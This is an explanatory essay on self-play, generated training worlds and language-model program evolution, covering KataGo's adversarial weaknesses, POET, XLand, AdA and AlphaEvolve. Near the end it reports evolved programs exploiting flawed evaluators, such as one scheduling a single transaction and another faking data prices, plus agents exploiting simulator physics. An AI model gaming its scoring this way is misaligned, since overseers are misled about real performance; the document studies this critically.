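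*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developers' own defence, after another year of training. An updated adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move, and took only 6% as much compute to train as that version. It used a new way to trick KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason.

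In the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds but not new ones. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. KataGo was harder to beat when it searched more, so the training did give some protection.

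The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. After training, the new network played at professional level, but the circular trap beat it too.

The new versions of the trap differ in details such as the size of the circle and the stones inside it. People who understand the idea find all the versions about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular examples without learning the idea, which is a failure to generalise within a single game. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit.

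Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An agent that only meets an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may gain little from exploring unusual positions. They haven't tested this explanation directly. Training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, might help but would take more compute.

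## Training agents in worlds that generate new tasks

AlphaZero always played an opponent as good as itself, but the board, pieces and goal never changed. An agent eventually runs out of things to learn from such a game.

Trial-and-error learning works by comparing attempts. The agent does more of whatever led to its better results and less of whatever led to its worse ones. Suppose it scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds with probability $p$. The variance of its score is

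$$p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p = 1/2$ and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. In those two cases, every attempt gets the same score, so there is nothing to compare. At a 99% success rate, the variance is about a twenty-fifth of its maximum.

Self-play keeps $p$ near a half until both sides play perfectly and every game ends the same way. Even before then, the agent only gets better at that one game. Researchers hope to solve both problems with programs that generate tasks. Such a program proposes a new task, checks that it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, and moves on to another once the agent has mastered it. If the tasks differ enough, skills that work on many of them should earn more reward than tricks that work on one.

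### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, made task generation part of a larger plan. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start from something simple and learn everything it needs to produce general AI. Clune contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent building blocks such as convolution one at a time and somebody eventually has to combine dozens or hundreds of them. The plan automates three parts of the work:

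1. **Architectures.** A search designs the network, as in the evolution of AmoebaNet.
2. **Learning algorithms.** An outer loop of training produces networks that are good at learning new tasks, which is called meta-learning.
3. **Environments.** A program generates the worlds in which agents learn, including the rewards.

Clune considers the third part the hardest and least understood. No amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because Go requires neither.

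Clune doubts that rewarding the program for worlds that make agents more intelligent would work, because a test of intelligence gives no signal until an agent is already fairly intelligent. Selecting bacteria by their IQ scores, for example, would not produce intelligence. The test could also mislead the search, since the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal. The Avida experiment supports the first point, because no population evolved the hardest logic function when only that function earned a reward.

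Clune, a leading advocate of the approach, accepts that an AI-GA would need extraordinary amounts of compute by 2019 standards, but cites Sutton's essay as a reason to favor methods that can use it. He thinks, with high uncertainty, that this path is more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. Language models have since borne out his forecast about useful systems, but their success is little evidence about which path will reach general AI first. He also says that the third part still needs many fundamental breakthroughs.

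### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

Clune and three colleagues at Uber AI Labs had already made a first attempt at the third part. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a network with about 2,800 weights. The first course is flat. POET then repeats three operations:

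1. It mutates courses that their walkers can already handle, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. A new course survives only if an existing walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and POET prefers unusual ones.
2. An evolution strategy, of the kind Salimans and colleagues used, improves each walker on its own course.
3. POET tries the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

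The third operation can improve a walker that has settled into a poor gait. In one run, the walker on the flat course shuffled along in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The original walker scored only 309 after the same amount of training without the transfer.

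The researchers trained new walkers directly on each of five courses that POET had invented and solved. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. In five attempts per course, the best score on any course was 39.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle, because they lost 100 points if they fell.

Training worked better when the researchers started a walker on flat ground and gradually raised the difficulty towards that of one of POET's courses. This often succeeded on the easiest group of courses but failed on the two harder groups.

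These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The researchers chose the target courses from those POET had already solved, so it couldn't fail on them. They also limited the gradual approach to the number of training steps POET had used along the line of courses leading to the target, at most about 25,000. A whole POET run could use up to 500,000 steps, because it trained as many as 20 walkers at once. A run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or 61,000 core-hours, 256 times as many as the ten-minute humanoid run on 1,440 cores.

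In a third, more convincing comparison, the researchers ran POET three more times with transfers switched off. It still trained many walkers on many courses, but the walkers couldn't share what they had learned. The walkers solved none of the hardest courses, which combine wide gaps, high stumps and very rough ground, so training many of them in parallel wasn't enough on its own.

POET can invent only a narrow range of courses, though. A few numbers describe each course's stumps, gaps, steps and roughness, and people set the maximum for each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can eventually "max out" the difficulty. The walker's body is also fixed, so some gaps would always be too wide to jump. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), says the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation. POET also produces a collection of specialists, whose skills transfer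 only to other obstacle courses.

### Six strategies from hide-and-seek

Opponents can also create new tasks for each other inside a fixed world. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders score 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. Hiders have some time to prepare before the seekers can move. Neither team gets a reward for touching a box or a ramp, but both learned to use them:

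| New strategy | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away before building | 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes as well | Later still |

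Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to stop when the hiders locked the ramps away, so box surfing surprised them. A seeker standing on a box can drag it along underneath because the simulation lets agents push themselves even when they aren't touching the ground, so the skill would be useless in the real world.

Compute made a clear difference. With the default settings, the agents took 34 hours and 132 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps away. Each update to the network used a batch of 64,000 short chunks of play by default. Halving the batch slowed training, and agents trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never learned to do it. The sequence of strategies also depended on randomising the walls and objects in every game. With less variety, the agents went through fewer stages and sometimes settled for cruder strategies.

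The researchers tested whether the agents had learned reusable skills by giving them separate tasks involving navigation, construction and remembering hidden objects, among other abilities. On several tests, agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster or ended up better than agents starting from scratch. The differences were "not drastic", which the researchers attribute to skills that were entangled and hard to adapt. Competition produced impressive behaviour, but little of it transferred, even to tasks in the same simulated physics.

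The possible strategies also depended on what people had put in the world. Agents in a world with boxes and ramps can learn to build forts and get into them, but they won't need to read, however long they play.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's XLand varies the goals as well as the world. Each task combines a 3D landscape, a set of other players and a goal for each player. The goals are built from a small set of relations, such as being near, seeing or holding something. For example, an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while being near a yellow sphere. In hide-and-seek, one player has to see the other, who has to avoid being seen. An agent gets a reward whenever its goal is met, so no human has to judge its performance.

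In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on about 700,000 of these games. A program chose tasks to suit each agent's current ability. The final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that people could solve, including versions of capture the flag, which it had never played. This is a low bar, since an agent can earn some reward by satisfying its goal for a moment.

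About 30 minutes of extra training on a new task often raised the agent's score a great deal, while agents starting from scratch often failed completely. This is better evidence of transfer than the hide-and-seek tests, although the new tasks used the same goals, objects and controls.

AdA (Adaptive Agent) had to learn new rules without extra training. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules that transform objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. The agent often couldn't see the rules, so it had to experiment.

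AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. It keeps its memory when the world resets between trials, so it can use what it discovered earlier. Its weights stay fixed during the test. The training produced a network that can learn, which is Clune's second part in practice.

The new version of XLand allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks, and the training program could draw on 25 billion of them. AdA trained for five weeks on 64 TPUs and was still improving at the end. Its 100 billion training steps are equivalent to about 420 years of play. At roughly 21 billion FLOP per step, training used about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of Grok 4's training compute. This estimate for AdA includes the network's calculations but not the simulation of the worlds. Sempere criticised the same omission in Cotra's estimate for evolution.

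Extra trials raised AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. The researchers also compared AdA with people on 30 handwritten tasks, where both had to work out the hidden rules. AdA improved from trial to trial about as quickly as the people did and scored higher, but some of the people complained of lag.

In one task that AdA couldn't solve, two objects have to end up close together, but they vanish if the player lifts or touches them. People used a third object to push them. Situations that require such a tool are extremely rare in XLand. So AdA adapted as quickly as people to new combinations of familiar problems but failed on a kind of problem that its training had hardly covered.

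### What a bigger network and more tasks added

Bauer and colleagues varied AdA's size and its supply of tasks separately. They compared versions whose main component, a Transformer, had between 6 million and 265 million weights. After the same number of training steps, larger versions did better, especially on harder tasks and when they had several trials.

Larger networks also need more compute for each step. With a fixed budget of $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, performance peaked at about 57 million weights. A network of that size could train for 23 billion steps, and the largest for only 5 billion. Inefficient software may partly explain this peak, because larger networks still did better when the researchers counted only the computation for learning, not for playing.

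Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also improved performance at both network sizes tested, and the larger networks gained more.

However, the number of tasks can be a misleading measure of variety. In another experiment, the researchers replaced 4,000 different landscapes with a single empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of objects, which kept the number of tasks about the same. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million weights did worse than smaller ones. With varied landscapes, performance kept improving up to 75 million weights, the largest size in that experiment. The two groups had different teachers, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that extra compute can be wasted when the world is too simple.

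AdA also relied on several training methods that people had devised:

- Choosing tasks at the edge of AdA's ability worked far better than choosing them at random.
- A standard recurrent network failed to adapt. Adding attention, which lets a network look back at specific memories, recovered most of the Transformer's performance.
- A network with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million when both started from scratch. It did better than the small one only after imitating a small, already trained network for the first 4 billion steps.

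The last result counts especially strongly against the view that compute is enough, because making the network bigger worsened its performance until the researchers found a better way to train it. People also designed the task generator. They chose XLand's shapes, relations and types of rule, and even $10^{40}$ combinations of these include no tasks in unrelated subjects such as tax law.

### Two arguments for going further

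In the 2024 paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Edward Hughes, who worked on AdA, and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that any route to superhuman AI has to include this kind of training. They define a system as open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. Its products are novel if, whatever the observer knows now, later ones become harder to predict, and learnable if studying more of the past ones makes later ones easier to predict. A clock isn't novel because it repeats itself, and television static isn't learnable because studying it longer doesn't make it easier to predict.

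The paper argues that superhuman AI would have to keep making discoveries that are new to people but that people can still learn from. A model trained on a fixed collection of data will eventually stop surprising someone who has studied it enough, so something has to keep supplying new data or tasks. This is fairly persuasive if one accepts that description of superhuman AI. But even if open-endedness is necessary, it isn't enough to produce general capabilities, since the paper counts AlphaGo as open-ended and AlphaGo played only Go.

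David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton make a related argument in "Era of Experience", an April 2025 paper. They predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data behind today's systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. These agents would keep learning for months or years instead of stopping at release. They would use world models, internal simulations that predict the results of their actions. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate when the goal is fitness, rather than from people's opinions of an answer.

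Experience is harder to exhaust than text, but getting it quickly can be difficult. AdA fitted 420 years of play into a few weeks because its world was a simulation. An agent that learns from people's health or laboratory experiments has to wait for the results, although many copies could collect them in parallel.

Sutton doesn't think simulators can spare agents the wait for real-world experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. If they are right, an agent can learn a great deal in generated worlds, but it will have to learn the rest at the speed of real events.

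### Results and announcements since 2025

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that follows instructions, talks to its user and acts in many 3D video games. The researchers also placed it in photorealistic worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive environments from text descriptions. They report that SIMA 2 could act in these unfamiliar worlds and then improve using only experience it had generated itself.

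This removes one limit of XLand, since nobody has to write the objects and rules of each world by hand. SIMA 2 uses Google's Gemini models to propose the tasks and judge the attempts. Those judgments are less reliable than XLand's scores, because XLand's rules determined exactly when a goal was true.

SIMA 2 also starts with far more knowledge than AdA did, because it is built on a Gemini model and learned from human demonstrations before practising on its own. Much of its breadth therefore probably comes from human data rather than from the generated worlds. Its developers call it a research project and note that its memory is relatively short, which would be a problem for an agent meant to learn for months.

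The companies founded on learning from experience have mostly announced plans. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". By April 2026, the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026).

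In June, Ineffable Intelligence chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). It added six "cofounders" in September. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, says the company plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing breakthroughs. Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, has a similar aim.

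These announcements show that investors will pay for the compute, but they aren't evidence that the method works outside games. Exame attributes Ineffable's valuation partly to Silver's record with AlphaZero.

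## Language models that evolve programs: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The agents in XLand learned about their world almost entirely from play, and AutoML-Zero started with even less. It changed programs at random, and most random changes make a program worse or stop it from running. A language model trained on human-written code can suggest changes that are much more likely to work. DeepMind built two systems on this idea, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Both evolve programs without changing the language model itself.

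### How the loop works

AlphaEvolve's loop has four steps, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain:

1. A person writes a few simple programs to start from and the code for the evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs from its archive and puts them in a prompt for the language model, together with any advice from the user.
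3. The language model writes a changed version of a program.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new program. If it does well, it can become a parent in later rounds.

Suppose a mathematician wants to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without making any triangles or four-sided loops. A standard search would start with random lines and keep adding or removing them. FunSearch would instead evolve a program that draws the lines. Calling a language model takes far more compute than changing one line, but FunSearch may need to try thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. Many of the best mathematical objects have a regular structure that a short program can describe, while mediocre ones usually don't.

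FunSearch's best-known result was on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible on a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three are in a line (lines can wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record.

AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that search for a solution rather than programs that output one directly. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best solution so far, and it is scored on the quality of what it finds. One language-model call can therefore lead to millions of trials run by ordinary code, each of which takes little compute. The programs that do best may shift during a run from those that explore widely to those that make small refinements.

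The two systems differ in several other ways:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |
| Language-model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Benefits from the best available |
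| Prompt | Previous solutions only | Detailed context and feedback |

AlphaEvolve needs about a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch. But the two systems' models, prompts and evaluators all differ, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

### Matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it recursively gives 49 for the 4×4 case. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), calls Strassen's method the best previously known "in this setting".

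This claim needs a qualification, because there was already a method with 48 multiplications in 1968. Shmuel Winograd had noticed that

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2.$$

Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4×4 matrices is a sum of four products, so Winograd's formula uses two multiplications per entry, or 32 in total, plus those needed for terms like $x_1x_2$ and $y_1y_2$. The $x$ terms depend only on a row of the first matrix and the $y$ terms only on a column of the second, so the method can reuse them across entries. Each set takes 8 multiplications, which brings the total to 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

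Winograd's formula works only if $xy = yx$. That is true of complex numbers but not of matrices, so the formula can't multiply large matrices by treating blocks of them as entries. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods can. When applied repeatedly to ever smaller blocks, AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^{2.792}$ steps, compared with $n^{2.807}$ for Strassen's. So AlphaEvolve's result is new for methods that work on blocks, but it isn't the smallest number of multiplications for 4×4 complex matrices.

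Mathematicians already knew methods that are much faster than either for extremely large matrices. The best possible method would take roughly $n^\omega$ steps to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices, and by 2025 mathematicians had shown that $\omega < 2.371339$. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound to 2.371177. Ignoring constant factors, this would save about 0.2% of the work for matrices with a million rows. The improvement is tiny, but comparable to most from the last 40 years.

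The proof technique turns the question into an optimization problem, and any valid solution proves an upper bound on $\omega$. This makes the evaluator unusually reliable, and the researchers also confirmed the final bound in exact arithmetic. Before using AlphaEvolve, they rewrote the problem so that GPUs could handle about 7 million adjustable numbers, up from about 25,000, and solved it by gradient descent. This gave 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then modified their program, which gave the other 40%. Each version ran for about five hours on one GPU.

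AlphaEvolve's share may come partly from extra running time. The best results came when each new program started from its parent's best solution, so later programs benefited from all the optimization before them. Dupont and colleagues don't report how far their own program would have got with the same extra hours. They expect larger improvements to need new mathematical ideas.

### Savings inside Google

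Google DeepMind also reports practical uses. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming AI chip. It also made a kernel, a small piece of code that runs constantly during training, 23% faster. This cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses, by 1%.

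The 23% speedup cuts total training time by only 1% because the kernel accounts for only about 5% of that time. At Google's scale, 1% is worth a lot of money. But if the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, it grows by 1% about every two days, so one such saving has little effect on the pace of AI research. The announcement says this kind of work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. All these figures come from Google, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

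People could already measure success reliably on each of these tasks, by timing a kernel, verifying that a circuit still gave the right answers, or counting idle machines. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve can be applied to any problem whose solution is an algorithm that code can check. That covers a wide range of problems, but each run produces a program for just one. A faster kernel doesn't help with the next mathematics problem, except by slightly speeding up the language model's training.

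### Sixty-seven mathematics problems

Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them, improved several and fell short on others. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. The researchers also published their failures, so their results are better evidence of what AlphaEvolve can do than its original announcement.

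In some experiments, the researchers looked for a general construction instead of a solution for one size of problem. They scored each program on many sizes at once and showed AlphaEvolve good solutions only for small ones. On one problem, AlphaEvolve found a pattern, an AI system called Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into a computer-checkable form. The programs did generalize, but only from small cases to larger cases of the same problem.

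AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, it searched for the smallest possible Nikodym sets on a $q \times q$ grid. For every point in the grid, a Nikodym set contains almost all of some line through that point. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only a number of points proportional to $q\log q$. The researchers then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, without explaining how. It made rapid progress and eventually found several ways to do it.

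Better language models helped too, though not everywhere. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times more per token. The cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Georgiev and colleagues also tried 20 parallel threads instead of 2, which found good solutions much sooner but took more language-model calls overall.

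They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that mathematicians could have reached by combining standard ideas, with enough time. They don't think it is the right tool for problems that need deep new insights. Its best results depended on ideas that people already had, so it provides only limited evidence for the claim that a simple loop needs no new ideas.

### Twenty dollars per problem

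The results so far come from complete systems, so we can't tell from them how much evolution added to what the language model could have done alone. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods, independent sampling and sequential sampling. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system from Sakana AI that works much like AlphaEvolve.

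In sequential sampling, the language model writes 20 programs. The prompt for the next 20 includes 3 of the programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. The method starts again from scratch after 10 rounds and keeps the best program from the whole search.

Every method got the same $20 budget for each of nine problems from AlphaEvolve's announcement, and the same prompts with little expert advice. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These are five of the nine:

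| Problem | Goal | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
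| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

AlphaEvolve isn't part of the equal-budget comparison because it probably cost much more to run and used more expert advice. Those advantages may help explain why all three $20 searches fell far short of its result on the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve reached 593, beating the previous record by one.

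The comparison is fair to ShinkaEvolve in most respects. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because it wasn't competitive with the default ones, and two of them worked at Sakana AI, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The comparison's main weakness is that they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a second run might have changed the result on any problem.

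On the uncertainty inequality, changing the formulation of the problem helped more than changing the search method. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and all three methods lowered it to 0.3521 with the usual formulation, which builds a function from four adjustable terms. When the researchers allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This further improvement was roughly twenty times as large as the first. A person had to devise the new formulation because none of these systems changes the problem it is given.

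Hints in the prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and advice such as placing circles at the corners. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to correct its particular mistakes. If two systems use different prompts, a difference in their results may be due to the prompts.

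Gideoni and colleagues got similar results in programming. With 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 difficult optimization tasks. In 10 machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialized evolutionary system, in 6, but independent sampling did so in only 2. So on some tasks, seeing earlier programs helps a lot, even when they aren't selected by score.

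### Charging for tokens

Researchers usually compare these methods by the number of programs they generate. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue that this gives evolution a hidden advantage. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, which both get longer during a run, while a prompt for independent sampling contains only the task. One evolved program uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample uses 4,000 to 6,000, with an average ratio of about six to one.

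The study compared three evolutionary methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with independent sampling on five tasks. Each method had 40 separate runs of 200 rounds on every task, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Independent sampling had 8,000 samples per task. The best scores were compared at equal token cost, after removing programs that had exploited the scoring. The table shows evolution's score divided by independent sampling's, with the range across the three methods. The last column shows the results with another language model.

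| Task | Samples for the price of one evolved program | GPT-5 mini | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast (sending data between data centers) | 5.8 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
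| PRISM (serving language models) | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution won by 23% to 28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem.

These margins are lower limits. The comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary runs. Evolution was still improving at that point, but gains from sampling had slowed a lot. The last doubling of the sampling budget added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6% on any task.

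A small percentage difference can also be important. In circle packing, a 4% advantage separates a record from a mediocre answer. EvoX's best packing scored about 2.636, so a ratio of 1.04 means independent sampling reached only about 2.53. The record before AlphaEvolve was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve improved it by less than 0.1%.

The best evidence for evolution comes from the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it won by more than 5% on all nine pairs. It won by over 50% on Cloudcast, where it had barely won with GPT-5 mini. Oved and colleagues therefore say they haven't settled how much evolution helps. Their stronger finding is that counting programs instead of tokens gives evolution about six times the budget of the method it is compared with.

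The search uses little compute by the standards of model training. Across 40 runs of one method on one task, the average run took 194 million tokens. The runs used GPT-5 mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. If the model used 100 billion parameters per token, at 2 FLOP each, the average run would have needed about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. Nearly all the compute behind an evolved program probably went into training the language model.

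### Why more runs find more exploits

Keeping the best result from many runs raises the top score even if the method stays the same. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one run's best score is at most $x$. If the runs are independent, all $N$ of them stay at or below $x$ with probability $F(x)^N$, so

$$P(\text{top score} > x) = 1 - F(x)^N.$$

If a single run produces a given program with probability $p$, then $N$ independent runs produce it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. This applies both to excellent solutions and to programs that exploit flaws in the scoring.

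Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, an earlier paper by the same team, found a striking example in the transaction-scheduling task. A program has to put 100 database transactions in an order that finishes quickly, and it does this for three separate workloads. If the three schedules take a total time $T$, the score is

$$\frac{10^6}{1+T}.$$

The best valid program had $T = 227$ and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program had $T = 46$ and scored 21,277, but it scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that every transaction was included.

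This exploit appeared in two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs, which suggests that $p$ is about 5%, though two cases are too few for a good estimate. At that rate, the chance of the exploit appearing at least once is 14% in three runs, 40% in ten and 87% in forty. Published studies often use one to three runs, so they would usually miss the flaw in the evaluator. A company that runs the search hundreds of times would almost certainly find the exploit, which would look like its best result.

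Evolution makes this worse within a run, because a program that scores highly through an exploit is likely to become a parent. In the worst run, Oved and colleagues found that the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. AdaEvolve appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of five on this task, but its advantage fell to 2% after they removed such programs. They also found a Cloudcast program that supplied its own false prices for sending data, which the evaluator accepted.

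A check that every transaction is present would have stopped the scheduling exploit. But somebody has to think of each check, and a flaw that affects one run in a thousand may not show up until the search has used a lot of compute. Extra compute is therefore most useful when the evaluator is as reliable as the one for the matrix exponent.

Noise has a similar effect, since the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for the best way to organize several language-model calls when answering competition mathematics questions. The searches tested each candidate three times on the 30 questions from 2024, and the winners scored more than 10 percentage points lower on the 2025 questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5 points, and it outperformed every search that used these noisy tests.

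### When evolution pays

The Heilbronn problem is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The version in AlphaEvolve's announcement has 11 points. Moving one point changes 45 of the 165 small triangles, so enlarging one triangle often shrinks others. Oved and colleagues think evolution did well on this problem because edits to a good program can keep improving it over many steps. On the other four tasks, a fresh attempt with GPT-5 mini was nearly as good as evolution.

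A simple model shows why the length of the path matters. Suppose a good program needs $m$ separate improvements, and the language model gets each one right with probability $q$. An independent sample has to get all of them right at once, which takes $1/q^m$ attempts on average. Evolution can keep each improvement and work on the next, so it needs about $m/q$ attempts, but each costs as much as six samples. With $q = 0.1$, the costs are:

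| Improvements needed | Independent sampling | Evolution, in samples of equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 300 |

Evolution wastes tokens when one good idea is enough, but it soon becomes necessary when several must be combined. The model assumes that each improvement raises the score, much as Avida's organisms needed rewards for simpler functions.

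The right number of steps also depends on the language model. If a model can write most of the solution in one attempt, evolution has less left to improve. This could explain why evolution helped so much more on Cloudcast with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Oved and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also inferred from evolution's success on the Heilbronn problem that solving it takes many steps, so they can't yet predict which other tasks evolution will help with.

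The $20 experiments support the idea that building on earlier programs helps on this problem. Sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve's score of 0.0365, while independent sampling reached only 0.0334. Sequential sampling chose which programs to build on at random from those that ran, so it matched AlphaEvolve without selecting by score. ShinkaEvolve, which has a much more elaborate selection method, reached 0.0356.

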